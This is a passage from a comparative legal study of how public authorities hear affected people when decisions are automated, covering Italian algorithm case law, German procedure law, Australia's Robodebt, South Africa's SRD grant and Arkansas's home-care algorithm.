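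Ruling 2270/2019 leaves the official little to do in individual cases. The judges treated an algorithm as a general administrative rule, written by people, that must give a definite answer for every possible case. The authority therefore exercises its discretion when it designs the tool. It does not have to notify the parties at that stage, because the duty to notify does not cover general administrative acts, as Ramotti points out. The judges seem to have expected the courts to compensate for this, since they accepted that a judge might have to make "for the first time on a 'human' level" the assessments that software had made automatically. A teacher would then have to sue to have a person assess the case for the first time.

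In December 2019 the same court decided the ministry's appeal against one of the Lazio judgments on the transfers, in the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply its own directives in mathematical form, and that it had not been obliged to notify the teachers that a procedure had begun. The judges dismissed the appeal but replaced the Lazio court's reasoning. They accepted automation in principle, even for decisions that involve discretion, and derived three principles from EU law:

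- *Knowability.* Everyone has a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The authority must be able to explain who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, and which data and priorities it uses. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. A supplier can't object that its software is confidential, because it accepted the need for transparency when it put the software at the service of public power.
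- *Non-exclusivity.* The decision-making process must include a human contribution capable of checking the automated decision and of confirming or refuting it. The judges based this on Article 22 of the GDPR.
- *Non-discrimination.* Even if people can understand the algorithm and it is not the only basis for the decision, it must not discriminate. The authority may have to correct the input data to prevent this.

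Judgment 881/2020 of February 2020 restates these principles in nearly the same words, as the extracts in Benelli's *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* show.

The ministry lost on the first principle. It had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful, when it should have proved this by setting out at least the instructions it had given and how the software worked. A later ruling on the extraordinary transfers, reported in *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023), applies the same rule. The ministry was entitled to use an algorithm, but it had not shown that the transfers followed legitimate and comprehensible criteria. This may be the most useful part of the Italian case law for people contesting a decision, because the authority has to prove something they cannot see.

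### From leading the inquiry to checking the output

The judges in 8472/2019 also thought that courts should not rigidly apply all the detailed rules of Law 241/1990 to algorithmic decisions, since Parliament had written the statute before the technology existed. They gave as examples the rules on the notice of a procedure and the official in charge, adding that a machine obviously could not be that official. They required that the decision be attributable to the body with the legal power to take it, and said that this body "must be able to" verify the logic and legality of the results.

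In the Lazio court's model, an official gathers the facts, deals with the party and reaches a result with some help from software. The higher court allows software to do all of that, as long as an identifiable person can check the result and take responsibility for it.

How much checking this involves is unclear. The judges praise procedures in which software leads directly to the final decision, but they also require a human contribution within the process. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the check as a power that someone holds but need not use in every case. Non-exclusivity would then be about as weak as the British test for the intelligence services, which is met if someone could have intervened, even if they didn't. However, another passage requires authorities to guarantee a check on the results after the software has run, which suggests that the check must actually take place.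 The judges didn't explain whether it applies to each decision or to the system as a whole, and they didn't need to, because the ministry had already lost on transparency.

On either reading, attributing a decision to a person doesn't guarantee that the person considered the party's case. Suppose the benefits office is in Italy and respects all three principles. It publishes its €500 rule and explains it to the claimant. An official confirms that the program applied the rule correctly to the €1,800 deposit, and signs. The office can justify the result, a person could have overruled it, and the rule discriminates against nobody. But the claimant's letter may still be unopened, because the official didn't need it to check the output against the rule. The duty to assess her letter comes from Article 10 of Law 241/1990, and judgment 8472/2019 left it unclear which parts of that law still bind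 an authority that automates its decisions.

Responsibility might work indirectly, by giving the official a motive to read the file before signing. Article 28 of the Italian constitution makes officials personally liable for acts that violate rights. Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, relies on this article to argue that the final decision always belongs to the official, who must verify the system's proposal, rewrite it completely if necessary, and account for this in the reasons.

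This is plausible for a large or unusual decision. An official with three hundred refusals to confirm by Friday has less to fear from any one of them, and a mistake made by following the program is probably easier to excuse than one made by overruling it. Botti also thinks the official should not redo the whole inquiry, since the software would then add work instead of saving it. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide which parts of the file the official must read. The party's own submissions are good candidates, because a program that works from registers and bank data is likely to have missed them.

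The administrative court in Naples came closest to closing the gap, in judgment 7003/2022. In the extracts that Benelli reproduces, the court held that an algorithm can never lower the protection that Law 241/1990 gives. It named the official in charge, the duty to give reasons and the right to participate among the safeguards that still apply. For human control to serve its purpose, the court said, the official must be able to step in at any moment, talk to the party and check the data before the software processes them. On this view, an authority keeps a person in the procedure partly to hear the party. The court added that the safeguards should apply as early as the choice of the algorithm's parameters, since that is when the authority exercises its discretion.

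In 2022 the Lazio court adopted the principle of non-exclusivity in judgment 8313, but in judgment 8808 it repeated the 2018 argument that impersonal processing cannot legitimately replace human activity. A party in Italy can therefore still find support for the stricter view, though the higher court's rulings carry more weight.

### Can the official link the party and the algorithm?

Ramotti asks whether the official in charge is now the master or the servant of the software, and concludes that the official should be a bridge between the party and the algorithm. The official remains the party's contact, explains how the software works, supervises it and corrects it where necessary. This is possible at the start of the procedure, when people select the data and instruct the software, and at the end, when the official checks the result and adopts it. The official may be unable to follow how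 a machine-learning system reached its result, but can still verify the result and take responsibility for it.

Other Italian scholars doubt that this can work in a fully automated procedure. Cavallo Perin proposes that the authority announce its algorithm's decision and then open an exchange with the party, which would bring a person back in. According to Ramotti, Avanzini objects that Italian law has no rules for such an exchange, either before or after the decision, and that nobody would be there to conduct it, because full automation completely absorbs the role of the official in charge.

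Avanzini is right about fully automated procedures in the strict sense, almost by definition. If an official reads the party's reply and can change the result before it takes effect, the procedure is no longer fully automated. Ramotti's proposal makes more sense as a demand that authorities leave a pause between the software's output and the decision. The opening stage comes too early to help an individual, and the official who signs may not have written the instructions. In the teacher cases, the software made assignments for the whole country, while local school offices issued the decisions. Ramotti accepts that Law 241/1990 can hardly cover all this and calls for legislation.

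The software that assigns supply teachers illustrates the problems the official in this role would face. Alberti's *Il procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* describes how it works under a 2024 ministerial order. In the older procedure, an office summoned candidates in order of rank and each chose from the posts then available. Now candidates have to list the schools they would accept before they know which posts will be free. If the only free posts in a candidate's round are at schools the candidate did not list, the software treats this as a refusal. When a post opens at a listed school in a later round, the software continues from the last candidate it processed, so the post goes to someone with a lower score. The better-qualified candidate may get no supply post for the whole school year.

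Courts have upheld this arrangement, reasoning that schools need to fill posts quickly and that candidates should list their second-best options too. Alberti objects that it makes candidates suffer the consequences of a malfunction. He regards the software's output as a contribution to the inquiry, like an advisory opinion, from which an official may depart. Because the school office keeps the legal power to decide, Alberti argues that the official in charge should correct an unreasonable or mistaken result, whether or not the candidate complains.

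That would have helped the phase B teachers, whose assignments conflicted with the statute, but it is less certain to help the supply teacher. If the courts consider the software's treatment of unlisted schools lawful, the official has no acknowledged error to correct and may hesitate to depart from the ministry's order. Even if the teacher explains why she never refused anything and the official agrees, someone higher up would still have to change the rule.

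### The 2025 rulings and the new law on AI

The legislature has since adopted the three principles for particular fields, in Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code and in a 2024 decree on inspections of businesses. The decree combines non-exclusivity with the inspected business's right to express its view and contest the decision, so it at least connects the human check with what the business has to say.

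In judgment 4857/2025, a procurement case, the highest administrative court limited the principles in Article 30 to algorithmic decisions. According to the extracts in Benelli, the judges distinguished these from decisions "strictly entrusted" to people, which an algorithm merely supports. For algorithmic decisions, the judges saw a clear preference for letting parties examine the source code and data they need for their defence, even against a supplier's intellectual property rights. They also warned that disclosing the code of proprietary software could destroy its commercial value without helping the person who asked for it.

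The distinction is reasonable if a person actually decides. The party can then rely on the whole of Law 241/1990, and the official's reasoning matters more than the code. But the distinction also gives authorities a reason to describe their software as support, as the word "solely" does in Article 22. The party could then get neither access to the code nor a decision that an official has properly considered. A court applying 4857/2025 should first establish how officials use the tool in practice, as the Austrian court required in the employment service case.

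Judgment 4929/2025, of 6 June, concerned an authority that claimed not to have the requested information. Botti recounts that private parties had asked for documents from another party's file on regional farm subsidies. The authority replied that fully automated algorithms assessed the subsidies in a central system, and that it could extract the data only by commissioning the body that ran the national agricultural database. The judges rejected this, holding that an authority with primary responsibility for managing and paying subsidies cannot use the opacity of its own computer systems as an excuse.

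The applicants wanted documents, not source code, but the ruling also matters for the official in charge. An official who has to commission an outside body to see the data behind a payment cannot check the payment or answer a party who disputes it. Botti similarly notes that refusing such a request could suggest the authority had decided without full access to the basis for its decision.

Law 132/2025, Italy's first general law on AI, came into force on 10 October 2025. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support decision-making, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for the procedure and its result. Authorities must ensure that those affected can find out how the AI works and trace its use. They must also train the staff who use it, within their existing budgets. As written, the law is close to the Lazio court's position of 2018 and stricter than judgment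 8472/2019, which let software lead directly to the final decision.

However, the law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which excludes purely rule-based software. If the teacher software was a rule-based matching program, as it seems to have been, Article 14 would probably not apply to it. A machine-learning fraud score would then come under the strict rule, while the €500 rule and the next round of teacher transfers would stay under the more permissive case law. Article 14 also does not require the official to consider what the party has submitted. An official who studies the system's draft carefully but never opens the claimant's letter could comply with it, and the claimant would have to base any complaint on Article 10 of the 1990 statute.

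## Hearing the party while the outcome can still change

In the housing benefit case, the claimant's letter reached the office after the program had flagged her deposit and before the office refused her claim. The office could instead have consulted claimants when it wrote the €500 rule, asked about unusual deposits on the application form, or waited for her to object to the refusal. The timing affects which mistakes she can correct and who has to do the work.

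### Four moments for a hearing

Consultation on a system's design can correct the rule. A tenants' association could have told the office that relatives often lend each other money, and the office could have added an exception for repaid loans. Ferrari Zumbini explains that this early stage matters more once an authority automates, because someone has to fix in advance how much each factor will count, such as a patient's age and the severity of their condition on a hospital waiting list. In another example, a city hires a company to optimise its bus routes. Moving a stop 900 metres may improve the network but make the service worse for some residents. If the city accepts the program's single plan, the company's technicians have in effect decided whose journey matters more. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the city should instead choose between several plans with different weightings. Residents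 could also comment on those plans.

A consultation takes time before the launch and whenever the authority changes the rules, but none in individual cases. It suits systems that make thousands of similar decisions, particularly if the design requires choosing between competing interests. It can't establish the facts about a particular deposit, and the people a rule affects most may not be organised enough to take part.

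A party can also supply facts before the system processes the case, usually on the application form. This can correct missing or misleading data with little work for the authority. It suits applications and tax returns, where the party starts the procedure and knows the facts. But the party has to guess which facts will matter, and the claimant had no reason to mention her brother's transfer until the program counted it as income. If the authority opens the case itself, for example by comparing registers, the party may have no form to fill in.

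A party heard after the system produces its output but before the authority decides can respond to a definite proposal, disputing the data, how the program classified it and the authority's reading of the law. Waiting for replies delays even undisputed decisions, and an official has to spend time on each reply. Hearing the party then is generally best when an authority wants to stop a benefit, reclaim money or impose a penalty, because the party has a lot to lose and a specific allegation to answer. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a person in Austria must be able to suspend an automated procedure before it ends and ask for a human assessment.

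An objection after the decision can in principle correct any of these mistakes, if the reviewer accepts new evidence and considers the case afresh. The authority reviews only the cases that people dispute, but the party has to notice the mistake, work out how to object, and live with the decision in the meantime. Relying on later objections therefore suits small decisions that are easy to reverse. The UK's safeguards for significant automated decisions also apply after the decision.

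### What German law gives up for automation

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) explicitly reduces the party's participation to accommodate automation. It has relaxed the procedure for computer-assisted decisions since 1976, and the legislature added rules on full automation in 2017.

In the text published by Germany's federal justice ministry, section 28(1) requires an authority to let the party comment on the relevant facts before it interferes with their rights. Section 28(2) no. 4 allows the authority to skip this hearing if it issues similar decisions in large numbers or uses automatic equipment. If it uses automatic equipment, section 37(5) allows it to omit the signature and the official's name, and to express the decision in codes that the recipient can clearly understand from the explanations provided. Section 39(2) no. 3 also allows it to leave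 out the reasons.

When an authority automates a decision, it may omit the hearing and the reasons only where the circumstances of the individual case don't require them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, favour reading these exceptions narrowly. They report that a leading commentary calls the exception for reasons dead law, and they think the legislature should also revise the exception for hearings, given what newer technology can do. In 1976, asking thousands of people for comments meant sending thousands of letters and sorting the replies by hand. An authority can now ask everyone through an online portal.

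These exceptions cover decisions that an authority issues "with the help of" automatic equipment, which includes decision support as well as full automation. An official who uses a program to prepare refusals may therefore be able to skip the hearing.

Section 35a deals with decisions that no official makes. An authority may issue them only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is the room an authority sometimes has to judge whether a vague legal concept fits the facts, with only limited review by the courts. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional public broadcasters issue fully automated fee notices. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention vehicle registration as another example and say that authorities have hardly used full automation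 so far.

The conditions in section 35a don't exclude every difficult case. A statute may use a phrase like "prevailing public interest" and leave the courts to review its application in full. The authority then has no margin of appreciation, but a program still can't apply the phrase reliably.

Breaking section 35a may also have mild consequences. Scholars tend to regard the resulting decision as unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach under section 46 if it clearly did not affect the result. If the authority automated a decision that called for discretion, the flaw is more serious and may make the decision void.

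In 2017 the legislature added a safeguard to section 24(1), which already required authorities to investigate the facts themselves. Under its new third sentence, an authority using automatic equipment must consider facts the party supplies if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not establish them. The claimant's loan to her brother is such a fact. The authority may not have to consider her argument that a repaid loan isn't income, because the sentence mentions only factual statements.

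### Can an authority consider a letter that nobody reads?

Section 24(1) places this duty on the authority and doesn't mention an official, so an authority can sometimes meet it without anyone reading the file. If the form has a box for repaid loans, and the program excludes the deposits that claimants enter there, the automatic procedure has established the fact. No one needs to read the file if the party has added nothing to it, either.

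A letter in the claimant's own words is different because someone has to find the relevant fact in it and see why it matters. A program that compares deposits with €500 can do neither. If the office scans the letter and the program then issues the refusal, the office has received the fact without considering it. The wording would probably allow a language model to sort the letters and send the relevant ones to officials, but if the model overlooked the loan, the office would still have failed in its duty. For facts that the form did not anticipate, the safe course is for an official to read what the party wrote before the decision goes out.

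German tax law gives parties a way to be heard without requiring an official to check every case. A taxpayer can use a special section of the tax return to ask for an official to handle it. Officials also check a random selection of returns and any that a risk management system flags under confidential criteria. The Administrative Procedure Act and the social welfare code don't specify how a party can get an official's attention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this is defensible because those codes cover too many kinds of procedure for one strict rule. A benefits office could still add a similar section to its own form. It would need to make the section easy to find and delay the decision until an official had dealt with the entry.

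Bavaria's 2022 digitalisation act doesn't contain section 35a's restrictions on full automation, but it requires authorities that automate fully to offer non-digital advice and hearings, and to provide contact details that are easy to find and always available. This gives the claimant someone to talk to, though it's less clear that the conversation must take place before the refusal. The federal Act may also change, as the federal government planned to bring another amending bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

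### Mrs Ratatouille and the Amsterdam screenshot

In Conticelli's hypothetical, a restaurant owner called Mrs Ratatouille is applying for a €5,000 bonus when the platform turns her away without giving reasons or a chance to correct the form. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and rapporteurs for nine other legal systems explain what she could do about it.

The study took the hypothetical from a case that the Dutch rapporteur presented. The Dutch answer compares it with a ruling by the District Court of Amsterdam on 17 May 2022. A man had applied for COVID-19 support through a digital form, which stopped him with a message that his housing costs were too low. He objected to the message, using a screenshot. The authority replied that a screenshot was not a decision, so he could neither object nor appeal. The court disagreed, reasoning that an email can be a decision, that the message was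 meant to have a legal effect, and that it contained the reason for the refusal. If the authority had been right, the man would have had no chance to put his case before or after the refusal.

The answers from six of the countries differ mainly in what a court would examine and what it could do.

| Country | Status of the message | What a court would examine | What she could obtain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
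| Austria | An official notification refusing the bonus | The reasons for the block and the facts, which the court establishes itself | The court's own decision on the bonus |
| Germany | A decision, because the office treats the matter as settled | The missing reasons and her eligibility | The bonus if she is eligible; otherwise the refusal stands despite its flaws |
| Netherlands | A decision, like the Amsterdam screenshot | The authority's choices and the algorithm's data and assumptions | A review by the authority first, then by a court |
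| Italy | An automated decision | The rule, the data and the lack of an official to turn to | A court's assessment, possibly the first by a human |
| United Kingdom | A decision open to judicial review | Whether the refusal was unreasonable, and the lack of reasons | A ruling that the refusal was unlawful |
| United States | A final denial, which courts can review | Whether she received notice of the grounds | Uncertain, because she must first prove a concrete injury |

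In *Rahoi v. Internal Revenue Service* (2021), an American federal court dismissed a similar claim because the man who brought it had not shown a sufficient injury. He said that the tax authority had failed to fix a computer error that cost him a pandemic payment, but the court never considered whether he was right. The American rapporteurs caution that the ruling may depend on principles particular to tax law.

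All six answers are stronger on remedies after the refusal than on a hearing before it. In Germany, the courts hold that refusing an application doesn't interfere with an existing right, so section 28(1) doesn't require a hearing. Most legal scholars disagree. The authority may also supply the missing reasons during the objection procedure or in court. By then, Mrs Ratatouille has had to contest the refusal without knowing its basis. Her request to the office for an explanation doesn't count as an objection.

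The Italian answer comes closer to requiring an earlier opportunity. Under it, the ban on resubmitting the application violates the principle of non-exclusivity, which normally entitles the applicant to an official's involvement. Parona, who wrote the EU answer in Zußner and Wang, goes further, finding that an EU body would have breached the applicant's right to be heard under Article 41 of the Charter. Parona also cites the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which requires a person to re-examine an automated result individually before an authority takes an adverse measure. That ruling concerned the automated analysis of communications data for national security, so it may not extend to refusing a grant.

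In Austria, a judge can correct the facts only after the refusal. This could soon affect more cases, because a draft published by the Austrian Parliament would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure. A judge might then be the first person to look at an application.

Automating emergency grants is attractive because people need the money quickly. A platform could immediately pay applicants who clearly qualify and hold back only the refusals. If it showed Mrs Ratatouille which condition she had failed and let her correct the entry, she could fix a clerical mistake without taking up an official's time. Officials would then need to look only at cases where the applicant still disagreed.

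### Robodebt

An opportunity to respond before the decision may be worth little if the authority uses it to shift its own job of investigating onto the party. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this to hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019.

People on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held annual income figures from employers. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the two sets of records. If they didn't match and the recipient supplied no detailed figures, the system spread the income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. That period was often the whole year, even if the person had worked for only part of it.

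Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she has no income while on benefits. The system averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which assigns her A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owes none of this, because the entire debt comes from the averaging.

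Centrelink had used averaging before, but officials had investigated far fewer discrepancies and could obtain payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the department largely left this work to recipients. It wrote to them about the tax office's figure and asked them to confirm or update it online. Anyone who disagreed had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, although Centrelink had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. In practice, recipients had to prove that they did not owe a debt, even though the law required the department to have evidence that they did.

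The people affected formally had a right to respond after the system produced its output and before the decision was made. But the early letters did not properly explain averaging. The annual figure was often correct, so a person could truthfully confirm it and incur a debt by doing so. Some people had moved and never received the letter. The department treated silence as permission to average, much as Michigan's unemployment fraud system turned unanswered questionnaires into findings against claimants. Those who did reply often had to reconstruct their income fortnight by fortnight on a confusing website. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters had omitted the dedicated helpline's number.

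A duty like the one in section 24(1) of the German Act would have required the department to establish the fortnightly income itself and to consider a recipient's explanation even if the website had no field for it.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government conceded the point in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, and stopped relying on averaged income alone. It had claimed about A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million from about 381,000 of them.

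The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also heard evidence about recipients who had killed themselves. According to the Commission's figures, the scheme also lost money. The government had expected to save about A$4.7 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million, a net cost of A$565 million before counting the damage to recipients.

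### When a later hearing is enough

The best argument for deciding first and hearing people afterwards is that most of them have nothing to dispute. Suppose an authority sends 100,000 routine fee notices and 2,000 people object. Hearing everyone beforehand for 15 minutes each would take officials 25,000 hours, while handling the objections at an hour each would take 2,000. The authority can refund anyone it has overcharged, and everyone else gets their notice sooner. The argument is good for something like a broadcasting fee, and better still for a favourable decision based on what the applicant said. Section 28(2) no. 3 of the German Act accordingly lets an authority skip the hearing if it won't depart from the facts the party gave to their disadvantage.

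However, the calculation assumes that an earlier hearing requires an official to work on every file. The authority could send proposed notices and read only the replies. If 2,000 people replied, the work would be about the same, and the main drawback would be a delay of perhaps two weeks. More people would probably write, since commenting on a proposal is easier than filing an objection, but some of them would point out mistakes that the authority would otherwise never hear about. Saving staff time is therefore a good reason not to read the files of people who don't reply, but it does less to justify deciding before anyone can reply. The need for speed is a better reason to decide first, as with an emergency payment that the authority can check later.

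Under American constitutional law, when a person must be heard depends partly on what happens to them while they wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before an authority stopped welfare payments, because an eligible person could otherwise have nothing to live on. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed an authority to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. It noted that disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that the decisions relied largely on medical reports. But the recipient could see the evidence and reply in writing before the payments stopped, so even *Mathews* doesn't support hearing people only afterwards. Housing benefit is closer to the payments in *Goldberg*, since a claimant could fall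 behind with her rent while waiting for an appeal.

A later hearing can be enough if the authority can undo the harm. This usually means the amount is small or collection waits until the authority has dealt with the objection. The notice has to show the data and the rule clearly enough for the recipient to spot a mistake. Objecting must be easy, and the reviewer must be able to accept new evidence, because a review confined to the system's own data may repeat the error. If the authority claims a debt, it must still bear the burden of proof.

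The authority also needs to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody disputes. If 10% of the 100,000 fee notices are wrong and 2,000 people object, at least 8,000 errors go undisputed. A low objection rate may mean that the decisions are good, but it may also mean that people didn't understand them or decided that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

Successful objections also have to lead to changes in the system. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging people's incomes could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years.

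## Getting what the party said to the person who decides

A well-timed hearing still fails if the party's answer never reaches the official. In a paper procedure, the letter went into the file, where the official could read it. Many authorities now pass the answer through several pieces of software. A form sorts it into fields, a database stores them, a program may condense whatever doesn't fit, and the official works from a screen that shows part of the result. Part of the answer can be lost or changed at each step, and the official usually can't tell.

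### Five points on their way to the official

Suppose the benefits office replaces paper letters with an online reply form and adds a language model that summarises what claimants write. The office gives the claimant 14 days to respond to the proposed refusal. She makes five points. Her rent has risen from €640 to €690. She no longer works at a café, although the employment register still lists the job. The €1,800 was her brother repaying a loan. A repaid loan isn't income under the benefit rules. On day 13, she uploads a record of the original transfer to her brother, which her bank sent her that day.

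| Point | Form | Database | Summary | Official's screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher rent | Has a field for it | Stores €690 | Leaves it out, as the field already covers it | €690 |
| Job ended | Has a field for it | Restores the job at the nightly register update | Leaves it out, as the field already covers it | Café wages |
| Loan repaid | Offers "wages", "gift", "sale" and "other", with a text box | Stores "other" and the text | "Claimant received the money from her brother" | Money from her brother |
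| Repaid loans aren't income | Text box | Stores the text | Leaves it out | Nothing |
| Transfer record | Accepts the upload | Stores the file | Dates from day 10 | A draft refusal from day 10 |

Only the rent reached the official intact. The café job reappeared because the office gave the register priority whenever it conflicted with what a claimant entered. The form had no option for a loan, so the official could learn of it only from the summary, which mentioned the brother but left out why he paid. The legal argument was left out because the office had instructed the model to list new facts, and an argument about the rules isn't a new fact. The transfer record met the deadline but arrived after the program had produced its draft on day 10, and the program didn't run again when a document arrived.

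An official could study this screen for half an hour and still refuse the claim, because she would see a woman with café wages and an unexplained €1,800 from a relative. Her role isn't merely formal, since she weighs everything in front of her. She may even have the power to remove the deposit, but she has no reason to use it.

Each of these losses is fairly easy to prevent. The office could add "loan repayment" to the form, flag conflicts with the register instead of overwriting the claimant's entry, and have the program recalculate when new evidence comes in, though no form can anticipate every explanation.

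### South Africa: evidence the form could not accept

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government introduced it in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. Applicants must have an income of no more than R624 a month.

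The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants' means. Applicants declare that they have insufficient means and answer a questionnaire. SASSA then looks for them in the databases of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Department of Home Affairs. It also has their bank check how much money came into their account that month. If the deposits exceed R624, SASSA refuses the grant, whatever the money was for. If the database and bank results conflict, SASSA follows the bank's.

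Both checks make mistakes that an applicant could easily explain. The parties to the case accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stay on them after they stop working or studying. The bank check counts money an applicant is holding for a relative. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that it can also count a temporary loan. This is the same mistake as the one about the claimant's €1,800, but it affects people with far lower incomes.

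The online form gave applicants nowhere to explain and let them upload only what its questions required. They could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, again only online, but regulation 6(c) barred any evidence or information they had not given SASSA when they applied. An applicant therefore couldn't prove that a deposit was a loan, because the form didn't accept the proof and the tribunal couldn't consider anything not submitted with the application.

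Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. The government conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and argued that a wider one would take care of wrongful exclusions. Judge Twala replied that applicants would still lose out through the long delay between applying and having an appeal decided. On 23 January 2025 he made an order that would change the procedure at nearly every step:

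- People must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive.
- The regulations authorising the database and bank checks are invalid.
- Applicants may submit new evidence on appeal. The court achieved this by deleting the word "not" from regulation 6(c).

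He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold. But he upheld the questions on the form, including one about gifts and help from other people. SASSA could legitimately ask about all the money an applicant received, as long as it didn't treat all of it as income.

The judge went further than the evidence about lost explanations required. He accepted that a large public benefit needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these checks served the ulterior purpose of cutting the number of recipients to save money. The Treasury denied this. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million after new regulations in April 2022, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the same regulations lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, which would have excluded many people under any procedure.

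The High Court gave the state leave to appeal against the order in March 2025, and an appeal normally suspends an order of this kind. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that, at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the state's counsel said about 15 million people were on the system and replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Counsel also said that people wrongly excluded by outdated data could appeal and have the data corrected. Judge Meyer asked why people who couldn't afford a phone or use the platform could not get help at SASSA's offices. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026.

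Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the claimants told the appeal judges that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. The 99% figure is evidence about the appeal procedure, but very little evidence about whether the refusals were correct. Nearly all appeals could fail because nearly all the refusals were correct. Most would also fail if a third of the refusals were wrong but the tribunal could consider only the original form, because appellants could not prove the mistake.

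SASSA could reduce the risk of paralysis by automating only the approvals and letting refused applicants explain why a deposit wasn't income. It might still have to handle millions of explanations, but software could sort many of them if the form included an option for loans and money held for others.

### Arkansas: nurses who could not change the hours

In Arkansas, nurses lost the power to act on what people told them. The state's ARChoices programme provides home care for people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Until 2016, a registered nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours of care.

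In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. It placed people in groups based on their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, and the group determined their hours. According to Arkansas Online, most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, while those who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine, could get more. The earlier programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56 hours. Almost half of the beneficiaries had their services reduced (*Elder v. Gillespie*, Eighth Circuit, 2022).

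A person could answer every question truthfully and the decisive fact could still go unrecorded. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) cites a memorandum by the claimants' lawyer about an amputee whose care the system reduced because he had no "foot problems". Any nurse in the room would have understood that this was because his foot had been amputated. But the question had no answer to show that he had lost the foot and needed more help as a result, and the nurse had no power to add hours to compensate.

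The Arkansas Department of Human Services said that federal rules left it no choice, because the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. In June 2018 a federal official confirmed by email that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". But Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who represented the beneficiaries, said that federal regulations didn't require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the department had used an electronic assessment while still letting nurses set the hours.

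The state could have let nurses depart from the calculated hours if they gave written reasons. That would have kept most of the consistency of an objective tool, which is reasonable to want because two nurses might give the same person quite different hours. Instead, the state chose a method in which the nurse's knowledge counted only if it fitted one of the tool's set answers.

The courts ruled against the department several times, mostly over what it had failed to tell people:

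- In November 2016 a federal district court held that the notices of reduced care were inadequate. It ordered the department to explain in plain terms why it was cutting benefits, with specific references to the method and the person's health.
- In February 2017 a state court temporarily stopped the department from cutting the hours of seven people under the algorithm. They alleged that the switch had cut care hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the ruling in which the state's Supreme Court upheld the order.
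- In May 2018 the state court found that the department had not properly announced the change when it adopted the rule. It barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly.

The department responded with an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the rule had not violated the order's express terms, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

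None of these rulings required the state to let a nurse change the hours. Since January 2019 the department has used a different tool. A nurse employed by a private company, Optum, visits the person and asks a set of questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to place the person in a tier.

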